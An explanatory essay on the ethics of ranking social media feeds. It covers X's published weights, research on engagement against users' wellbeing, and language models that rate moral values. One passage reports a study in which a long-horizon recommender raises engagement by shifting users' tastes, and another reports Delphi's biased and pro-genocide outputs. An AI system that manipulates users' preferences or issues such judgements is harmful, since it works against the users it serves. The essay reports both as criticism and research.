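# The ethics of social media feed ranking, and whether language models could improve it

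## How a social media feed is ranked

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Far more posts are available than any user will read, so the platform's software selects some and orders them. The simplest option is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The large platforms mostly default to predicting how each user will react to each post and putting the posts with the best predictions at the top. Reactions that a platform can measure, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, are called engagement, and ordering posts mainly by predicted engagement is called engagement ranking.

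The ethical argument about feeds is mostly about the ranking system's objective, the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. Critics say that maximising predicted engagement spreads hostility and shows people what provokes them instead of what they care about. Others think that people's behaviour is the best guide to what they want that a platform is likely to get. A newer proposal would have language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, judge which values each post expresses, so that a feed could favour values such as caring or tolerance. This would replace one part of a long chain of software and leave most of the rest unchanged.

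Facebook set the pattern with its News Feed, which in 2006 put friends' updates on a single page; until then users had to visit one another's profiles to find out what was new. By 2010 Facebook was ordering the feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which treated each interaction with an item, such as a comment or a like, as an "edge". Each edge's score was the product of three numbers: how close the viewer was to the person behind it, a weight for that type of interaction, and a factor that shrank as the edge aged. The sum of these scores gave the item's rank. Over the next few years Facebook replaced this tally of past interactions with machine-learned models that use thousands of signals to estimate how likely a particular user is to react to a particular post. People still chose how much each type of reaction should count, and in 2018 Facebook raised the weight of comments.

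### X's published code

Platforms rarely publish how they rank their feeds, and most of what outsiders know in detail comes from X. The company, then called Twitter, released part of its recommendation code in March 2023. On January 10, 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the new version and to publish again every four weeks, and X's engineers posted it on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code is on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, in a repository named x-algorithm. The repository belongs to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI.

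The January release centres on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code, describes it as a port of Grok-1, a language model the company had already released openly. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. X's version takes in a viewer's history and a post, and outputs probabilities that the viewer will like, reply to or report the post, block its author, and so on.

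An update on May 15 added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run, along with components for analysing content, placing ads and finding posts. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reviewed the code and found that the pipeline still scores posts using a hand-tuned sum of 22 weighted actions, a method the newsletter's writer had assumed was gone.

X released the weights on August 13. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), explains that earlier releases had contained mostly a demonstration version of the model. The August release added the working weights, the filters, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code X uses to train and run its ranker. It made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

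### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Most of what follows about the August code comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the repository. When someone opens the For You feed, X's default, the software first gathers candidate posts to rank. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches beyond those accounts. It represents the user and each post as learned lists of numbers and fetches posts that look promising for that user. Together they bring in a few thousand candidates.

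Filtering removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted. It also removes old posts. Antipov puts the age limit at 48 hours, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds different limits for different sources of candidate posts.

The transformer then makes about sixty predictions for each remaining candidate. Most are probabilities that the viewer will take a particular action, and a few are quantities, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post. The design prevents candidates from influencing one another's predictions, so a post gets the same predictions whatever else is in the batch.

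The software combines the forecasts into one score, adjusts it and sorts. The adjustments are easy to overlook, and they do a good deal:

- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the feed.
- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
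- One post from a little-known author (under 1,000 followers, with under 1,000 views of the post) can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
- A last step spreads similar posts apart, giving up a little score for variety.

Fifty posts remain after this step. X then runs a further check on whether each may appear at all, and 35 reach the screen, with ads placed among them. The check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Part of it relies on classifiers, which are models that give a post a label or a score. X tunes one spam classifier to catch as much spam as it can, even though it then flags some legitimate posts by mistake. Those posts can disappear from the feeds of people who don't follow the author, while followers still see them.

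X's staff set the 75%, the 25% floor and the help for small authors because they decided that feeds should have some variety and that newcomers should get a chance. These settings don't come from predictions of how users will react. Engagement ranking on a real platform already includes editorial judgements, which is one reason to define it as ordering posts *mainly* by predicted engagement.

### The weighted sum

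The step that matters most for the ethical argument is the one that turns many forecasts into a single number. For a given viewer and a given post:

**score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)**

The sum runs over all the actions the model predicts. These are the main weights from August 2026:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
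| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A Business Insider reporter separately read the code and found the same figures after rounding, according to Social Media Today. A bonus raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 if the viewer and author follow each other and the post is an original.

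Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes the post has already received. X's developers added a comment to the code on August 14 to clarify this, because people had quickly divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X says the report weight is so large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, and would never affect the score otherwise. With these weights and probabilities, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term.

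Past reactions still affect ranking indirectly, because the model learns from them. If people with habits similar to a viewer's have tended to reject a certain kind of post, the model predicts a less favorable reaction from that viewer. According to X's notes, a hostile reaction counts for ranking only when the post reached the person through the home feed, which makes it harder for a group to share a link and lower a post's ranking with mass reports. Mass reports might still have other effects, such as on moderation.

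The formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second a user is predicted to spend viewing it. Thirty seconds would add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such arithmetic as an exchange rate, since the model's output may be scaled further before the weights are applied. The same caution applies to the example below, which illustrates the formula's logic but does not simulate X.

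### Two posts

Suppose the system has two candidates for one viewer. The first is calm, perhaps a friend's photographs of a finished garden. The model gives it a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The second is provocative, and the model gives it a 3% chance of each. Leaving every other action aside, the August weights yield:

- Calm post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.05 + 0.025 = **0.075**
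- Provocative post: 0.5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.015 + 0.15 = **0.165**

The viewer is more than three times as likely to like the calm post, but the provocative post scores more than twice as high. The calm post would rank lower even if the viewer followed its author and not the provocative post's author, because the provocative post's score would only fall to 75% of 0.165, or about 0.124.

The provocative post ranks higher than the calm one whenever a reply weighs more than 2.8 times as much as a like, so the result hardly depends on the exact weights. In August the ratio was 10. In Twitter's 2023 code it was 27, with a like weighted at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5 (*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*). Under those weights, the calm post would have scored 0.1175 and the provocative one 0.42. According to Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, X had raised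 the weight on a like to 0.708 by early December 2026 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). With that change, the calm post would rank higher only if the weight on an ordinary reply had meanwhile fallen below about 2.

Dislike of the provocative post can close the 0.09 gap between the two scores much more easily. If the viewer is 0.21 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on the provocative post than on the calm one, the weight of −43.2 on that tap eliminates the gap. For a report, a difference of 0.04 percentage points is enough. The formula therefore favours posts that people reply to and don't reject, rather than provocation as such, and the order of a feed can depend on how well the model predicts some very rare events.

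The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, noted that platforms often adjust their weights and that Twitter had already changed the file once since publishing it. In Mick's record, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, with three values in between. The weight for a like grew proportionally faster, so one probable "not interested" offset 86 probable likes in August but offsets 79 now.

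In November, X also added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, which are applied by a check built on Grok, the company's language model. According to X, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post with the reply label. The score of the provocative post above would drop to 0.015 if it got that label, but it might well not, because a post can start a quarrel without pushing people to reply. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because the public code shows the settings around it turned on but does not include the final one.

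### What X still withholds

That switch is a small example of a general problem. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out that the code that selects posts gives an incomplete picture without the models, data and parameters that go with it. Researchers complained again after the January 2026 release, saying in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that it did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. The August release addressed part of this complaint, mainly by including the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker.

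Outsiders cannot run the released code on X's users. It comes with synthetic data and scaled-down settings, and real people's histories stay private, as they should. But the formula only multiplies probabilities by weights, and the probabilities come from those histories. An outsider can see that a reply has ten times the weight of a like, but cannot find out how often the model predicts angry replies, or from whom. X also varies some settings between groups of users in experiments, so there may be no single feed algorithm on a given day.

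Published code does not prove what a company's servers run. Several Slashdot commenters raised this within hours, and one suspected that Musk's own posts get a boost that the repository would never show. Musk had already promised on July 15 to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to verify that the running system matches it, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source") reported. Until reviewers do that, the weights are best taken as X's account of its own system, though the account is detailed and independent readers agree on what is in it. Individual users in a pilot have a narrower tool, a page called Under the Hood, where they can download summary statistics on labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month.

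### A newer model with the same objective

X ranks its feed with a "Grok-based transformer". The model has the architecture of a language model, but its task is still to predict what a viewer will do, which doesn't require judging whether a post is kind, true or useful. If the ranking formula stays the same, better predictions make the feed more accurate at selecting posts that viewers will engage with.

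A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, takes this further. The commentator argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns to favour whatever collects them, and that populist and right-wing accounts collect a disproportionate share through insult and outrage, so the feed can favour these accounts without Musk ordering it. The claim about what the model learns follows from its design, but who gains from it is an empirical question that reading the code cannot settle.

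Changing which reactions count still leaves engagement as the objective. In October 2026, Musk said that X was working on better predictions of how long users look at a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). A feed built around finished reading might be much more pleasant than one built around replies. X also uses a language model to read posts, for example to check for reply bait, but only to adjust or filter a score that comes from elsewhere. The proposals for value ranking would make that kind of reading part of the objective, which would require running a model over every candidate post.

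### Amplification, polarization and preference

Arguments about how such a system affects people often refer to amplification, the extra exposure that a ranking gives a post compared with a baseline. If 1,000 people would see a post in chronological feeds and 1,500 see it in ranked ones, the ranking has amplified it by 50%. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A chronological feed contains nothing from accounts the user doesn't follow, so by that standard every stranger's post that Phoenix brings in counts as amplified.

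Affective polarization is dislike of people in the opposing political party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Two voters can agree on nearly every policy and still despise each other's party. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Some studies report this gap and others report only the rating of the other party, so their figures are not always comparable.

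The last two terms, revealed preference and stated preference, come from economics. A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judged by what they do, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Someone may open every quarrel in their feed and still sincerely say they would like to see fewer of them. Engagement ranking is based almost entirely on revealed preferences. X's system has some room for stated ones, since tapping "not interested" is close to an explicit statement and the feed sometimes includes a survey in its twelfth slot. But most people seldom make the effort to tap "not interested", while the system collects likes, replies and viewing time without having to ask for them.

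## The case against ranking by engagement, and the case for it

Hardly anyone defends ranking by engagement alone, and most critics accept that software has to choose the posts somehow. The dispute is about whether predicted reactions should be the main factor in ranking. Critics say that reactions are a poor measure of what people want and don't account for harm to others. They add that a system built to collect reactions may change what people want, and that it distributes public attention without anyone being accountable for the result.

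These complaints describe harms to different people, and fixing one may not help with another. A feed could show its reader exactly what they would want on reflection and still be full of lies about other people.

### What a reaction reveals

People often react to things they would rather not have seen. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, and introduce it with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Like the host, the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, not to earn advertising money, but it can observe only how long they stay.

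A user in the model looks at posts one at a time and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each post also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. The impulsive self responds only to the post on the screen, and with probability *p* it makes the user scroll on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and does so only if it expects to get more value from the posts than from spending the time elsewhere.

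An average visit then works out like this:

**posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)**

In each line, the first term covers the posts that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the posts that the user scrolls through after that, which bring no value and cost *W* apiece. Take *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose that the platform makes its posts gradually more moreish:

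| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.75 the user views 60% more posts than at the start and benefits 60% less from the visit. The platform sees only the middle column, which keeps improving until the user abruptly quits. In this example, use is highest at the setting where the user's benefit has fallen to zero.

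A platform can also lengthen visits by offering posts that stay interesting for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* raised to 0.875, the user again views eight posts, but the benefit is 8 instead of 2. The platform can't tell from the length of the visit which of these changes it has made.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit when no posts are very moreish and all are about equally valuable. Moreishness isn't always bad, since people may be glad to have seen a post that hooked them. But engagement can mislead even when nobody is acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos holds people for longer than a short one that answers the question.

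The model shows that people can use a feed more without benefiting more, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also rests on a moral assumption, that the preferences people hold on reflection are their real ones. Someone who enjoys an argument at night and regrets it the next morning may not accept that the regret reflects their real preferences better than the enjoyment did.

There is some evidence of a gap on real platforms between what people engage with and what they want to see. Shiffman's *Feed Ranking and Social Harms* quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with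 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase. Participants were also asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but they wanted no more for a post that was merely profane, so the gap may exist for only some kinds of toxic post.

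Ranking news by engagement has a further problem, which would remain even if readers had perfect self-control. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, compares it to selling apples by their looks, which would leave shoppers with delicious-looking apples that have very little taste. A reaction registers how good a post seems at that moment. That is most of what there is to judge in a joke or a photograph, but a headline can also be false. The most clickable headlines will be false more often than average, because dishonest publishers aren't limited to true ones.

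### People come back

Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, thinks platforms already know most of this. By his account, executives treat engagement as a means to keep people using the service in the long run, and would give up a good deal of engagement for better retention. In experiments, ranking feeds by engagement rather than chronologically typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10%.

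This is the best single argument for the defence. Opening an app tomorrow is a more deliberate act than tapping a post today, and in the model above it is the reflective self who decides to do it. Concern for retention has also led platforms to demote some of what critics dislike. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, give two examples:

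- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality adjustments, which mainly meant more clickbait and more links to pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

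However, retention can only rule out a feed that is worse than no feed, and can't identify the best one. The user in the table keeps coming back at every setting up to five-sixths, including those where nearly all the benefit has gone. Ranking for retention also does little to reduce hostility. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts such as clickbait from "sensitive" ones such as abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship, and reports that demoting sensitive posts often reduces retention. A company's long-term interest therefore gives it a reason to demote misleading headlines, but often not insults. Companies also don't always act on their long-term interest. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, says that many tie employees' performance targets to engagement, and Cunningham thinks that teams get such targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

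People may even return to a platform that they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students on the value of TikTok and Instagram. The students benefited from the apps by the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, but were worse off once the researchers counted the harm of being left out while others use them. This weakens the inference that a platform is good for people because they keep using it, though the finding is about whole platforms and doesn't show that a differently ranked TikTok would be any better.

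### Asking people instead

If behaviour is such doubtful evidence of what users want, a platform could ask them. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that it has to, because behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, which are people's preferences about which of their own desires to act on. Someone may fall for clickbait every day and wish they didn't. The paper probably overstates its claim, since muting an account or deleting an app can reveal such a preference. But such actions are rare compared with clicks and views, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that signals collected in bulk mostly record fast, emotional responses. A model trained on those signals learns much more about people's impulses than about their considered preferences.

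Defenders answer that what people say they want is no more reliable than what they click on. Many people would tell a survey that they want long articles about pension reform and then never open one. On this view, clicks show what people actually want, while survey answers can reflect who they would like to be, or how they want to appear to an interviewer. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom were working on Instagram's policies at the time, call the choice to engage a strong sign of genuine value. They note that news organisations also judge their own success by views and clicks. The general idea has some support outside social media. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better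 off than a uniform bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. People think more carefully about a purchase than a tap, so the result may not carry over to feeds.

Platforms' own surveys complicate both cases. Cunningham says that answers to most questions closely track engagement, and that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Companies that hoped users would reject sensitive posts were often disappointed. Some then tested different wordings and kept those whose answers best matched their own measures of quality, which is how Facebook came to ask people whether a post was "good for the world". The answers to such a survey partly reflect the company's own views. But when Facebook asked people whether they wanted to see more posts like a given one, using the answers apparently raised both retention and quality.

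Surveys are also hard to scale. Few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One company at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys more modestly, as a check on engagement. If people report being less satisfied after long visits than after short ones, the platform has reason to think it is showing them content they keep consuming but don't value, and should rely less on engagement.

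Users might still be able to train the feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models what they have to give up to do this. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working, on a service that earns more the longer it plays. If other music keeps the session running longer, and the listener presses play regardless, the service has no reason to switch to calm music. To change its behaviour, the listener has to use it less, and in the meantime gives up some of the music they wanted.

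### Costs that fall on other people

All of this concerns the user, but critics also see hostility on social media as what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. The textbook example is a factory whose customers like the product while its neighbours breathe the smoke. X's formula raises a post's score for an expected reply, angry or not, but has no term for the reply's effect on the stranger who receives it or on people who read the thread and think a little worse of one another.

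The penalties for blocks and reports don't fill this gap, because they depend on how the viewer is likely to react. A post that mocks immigrants may go mostly to people who enjoy it and have no reason to report it. As personalisation improves, the post reaches fewer people who would object.

Stanford researchers led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein note in Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) that platforms have added many signals beyond engagement, including surveys and measures of wellbeing, but that nearly all of these still concern the individual's experience. A system built on such signals cannot account for effects on society.

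The field experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran alongside their survey gives a rough idea of how hostility spreads from one user to others. They recruited 742 people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and for six weeks a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from half of them. This removed about 7% of what these participants would have seen. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. They also spent 9% less time on Facebook, so the toxic content had been good for the company's business. If the effect holds for users generally, showing people toxic posts does harm that can't be seen in their reactions, because some of them then write toxic posts that others read.

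Harm to public life is harder to trace to anyone's reactions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which users shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. Suppose a thousand people each see a few exaggerated stories about the other party and find them interesting. None of them would report being harmed, but they may be more willing to believe the worst about that party at the next election, and the result also affects people who have never used the app. In 2021 Facebook acted on this worry by no longer counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

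Defenders can accept that hostility has victims and still deny that the ranking is responsible. People were drawn to conflict long before feeds existed. Shiffman, herself a critic, mentions supermarket tabloids, the television news maxim "if it bleeds it leads", and drivers who slow down to look at accidents. She thinks social media adds something new because it connects people to many more bad actors, with few or no editors in between. But if people seek out quarrels under any system, changing the order of posts may achieve little, and laws against threats and rules against abuse would be better remedies.

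A more surprising argument for ranking by engagement is that readers may be worse off without hostile posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension to hide toxic posts from some of 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, again for six weeks. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same number of random non-toxic posts had no such effect, which suggests that losing the toxic posts caused the harm. Participants also became lonelier, and the harm was greatest for those whose feeds contained many posts from peers rather than celebrities and organisations. The researchers' explanation is that people learn even from hostile posts what those around them care about and are fighting over.

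This is one experiment on a modest number of desktop users, and the paper does not conclude that platforms should leave abuse alone. It treats the harm that hate speech does to its targets as well established, and suggests labeling toxic posts instead of hiding them. But the result makes it hard to treat "harmful content" as a single problem, because removing a post could hurt the reader and protect everyone else. If so, giving users more control won't solve the problem, since the people whose feeds do the most damage to others may be content with them.

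### Feeds that change what people want

So far, the argument has taken people's preferences as fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens if they aren't. A system that maximises engagement over a long period can do well by finding posts that suit a person's tastes. If some tastes lead to more engagement than others, it can also do well by moving people towards those tastes, even if nobody intends it to.

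They tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste is an angle on a circle, and a post is worth more to the user the closer its angle is to their taste. All users start with tastes of around 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Over time, users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy.

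One recommender was short-sighted and maximised only the immediate reaction. Another used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. A further version of the long-horizon system also had to choose posts that users would have valued under their original tastes, and under the tastes they would have developed if they had seen posts at random. The researchers then scored each system's choices by all of these standards:

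| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes formed on random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The plain long-horizon system got the most engagement of the three, 31% more than the short-sighted one, with posts that users would originally have considered nearly worthless. The users were satisfied, but only because the system had changed what satisfied them.

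Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that this incentive would appear, and they say that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. X's published formula scores each post by the reactions expected to that post, so it is closer to the short-sighted system, which also shifted tastes, but much less. But a company that tries many sets of weights and keeps the ones that retain users best over several months is doing a slow, manual version of long-horizon optimisation.

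Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that everything people read changes them, whether it comes from a newspaper, a friend or a chronological feed, so critics must explain which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have such an explanation. They use random posts as a stand-in for how tastes would change "naturally", and admit that this is crude and will sometimes flag harmless changes. Freezing people's tastes would be no better, since it would stop them from developing new interests. The reply is especially awkward for supporters of value ranking, because promoting tolerance in a feed to make its readers more tolerant is a deliberate attempt to change their preferences. Supporters can say that a disclosed aim the user has accepted differs from a drift that nobody chose or noticed, which is a good answer as long as the user really has accepted the aim.

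### Who gets heard

A feed divides an audience among speakers, including creators who depend on it for income and activists who depend on it for influence. *Amplified Speech*, a law review article, describes the history of free speech as largely a struggle over the means of amplification, from the printing press to the megaphone and now ranking algorithms. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* that theories of free expression offer little help in judging how platforms use their power over who gets heard.

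Critics object to how ranking by engagement divides the audience among creators. Arcamona and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the platforms, acknowledge a rich-get-richer effect in which exposure brings popular creators more engagement, which brings them more exposure. Two equally good posts can end up with very different audiences because one happened to get a few early likes. Ranking by engagement also rewards people who copy what has already worked. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis, which found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to repost other people's successful material.

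Critics also complain that nobody is accountable for the outcome. Speakers who lose their audience seldom learn why, and X's pilot page of statistics on visibility labels helps only a little. According to Cunningham, companies are under pressure to reduce sensitive posts without being seen to judge them, so they often demote a pattern of sharing that correlates with such posts. In 2020, managers told engineers on Facebook's News Feed to avoid words like "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of user preferences.

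Defenders point out that someone or something has to decide which posts people see, because there are too many to see them all. Watching everything on YouTube would take more than 17,000 years. Arcamona and colleagues report that before Instagram ranked its feed, people missed 70% of the posts in it, including almost half of those from their close connections. Newspaper editors used to decide who got heard, and few let people challenge their decisions. Ranking by reactions at least gives an unknown person with a good joke some chance of reaching a million people.

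This is a better reply to the complaint about fairness than to the one about accountability. A platform could keep engagement as its objective and still publish its rules, explain its demotions and let outsiders check them.

### No neutral order

The alternatives also have faults. Chronological feeds favour people who post often and people who post when their followers are awake. In 2020, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users chronological feeds, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, though the ranked feeds in the comparison used quality adjustments as well as engagement. Bernstein and his co-authors conclude that every feed embeds values and that designers should therefore choose those values openly.

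Defenders of engagement ranking reply that because every ordering favours something, they prefer one that depends on what billions of people do to one that depends on what a few officials or employees consider good. A company that ranks for virtue has to define virtue, and can then suppress whatever falls outside its definition. Vendrov and Nixon want feeds to serve users' values better, but they describe this danger in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. A system that can reduce anger can also increase it. It might dampen anger at a genocide, or at a government that failed to prepare for a hurricane, and an organisation that controlled it could bury criticism of itself. Political positions that reliably upset people would lose ground whether or not they were right.

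Engagement ranking is less neutral than this defence implies, since a company's staff choose the weights. But weighting replies is different from judging what a post says. A government that wanted to suppress its critics would find a score for "civility" much more useful than a weight on replies.

How much of this power a platform needs depends on the harm it is trying to reduce. To serve its users better, it mainly needs better evidence of what they want, which doesn't require a view of virtue. To protect other people, it has to decide what counts as hostility, because it can't rely on users who enjoy hostility to do so. To reduce harm to public life, it also has to decide which kinds of political speech deserve less attention, and this decision raises the most serious worry about censorship.

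### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether what people want on reflection should override what they choose in the moment, and how much power a company should have over speech. Research can't settle these questions, but much of the disagreement depends on claims that researchers can test.

- **How often do use and benefit part, and for which posts?** If the gap is mostly a matter of clickbait, concern for retention already pushes platforms to close it. If it extends to hostile posts, retention may push the other way.
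- **Does the ranking add hostility, or only pass on what people would write and share anyway?** The comparison with tabloids is a good defence only if other orderings produce much the same result.
- **Do people who see less hostility come to dislike their opponents less?** Writing politer comments is not the same thing, and the externality argument is much stronger if attitudes change too.
- **How far do real feeds shift people's preferences?** A simulation can show that the incentive exists but not how large the effect is.
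- **How many users would a platform lose by ranking for something else?** If few people leave, their loyalty to engagement-ranked feeds says little about engagement ranking. If many leave, critics have to explain why so many people would give up something that was better for them.

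## Ranking by values that a language model reads in each post

A platform that ranks by something other than predicted reactions still needs a score for every candidate post. Users don't record whether a post was kind or fair, and paying people to rate posts is practical for a few hundred but not for a whole platform.

Value ranking uses language models to identify the values expressed in each post. Supporters give two reasons to think the models can do this. First, models learn from the great deal that people have written about how they judge one another's conduct. Second, social scientists have spent decades defining vague words such as "tolerance" so that different raters apply them in much the same way, and these definitions can go into a model's instructions.

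### Learning norms from confessions and advice columns

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to teach models everyday norms. It used 104,000 one-sentence situations. Most came from letters to the advice column Dear Abby, short everyday stories, or the titles of posts on Reddit forums where people confess to something or ask whether they behaved badly. Paid crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

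A single situation could prompt rules that favour different sides. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. Workers then labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including how many people would agree, whether the action is legal and how much social pressure surrounds it. Forbes and colleagues wanted to describe the norms of English-speaking North America, not to settle what is right.

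Delphi, a system from an overlapping group of researchers, was trained on this kind of material to give short moral assessments of situations that users typed in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi and its training set, 1.7 million judgements compiled from Social Chemistry and several other datasets. Delphi's output for "killing a bear" was "it's wrong", for killing one to save a child "it's okay", and for killing one to please a child "it's wrong". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of examples outside its training set. GPT-4, given no examples, matched 79.5%.

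In its public demonstration, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and visitors easily got racist, sexist or pro-genocide answers from it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that the website had a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues write that on unusual queries, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs," Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make.

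They also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements about rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them, most often when the statement concerned poor or homeless people. Delphi also judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, though people there consider it offensive. The crowd workers were mostly educated, white Americans, so some of these failures are unsurprising. Extra training on questions that Delphi had got wrong cut the share of rights statements it rejected to 0.7%.

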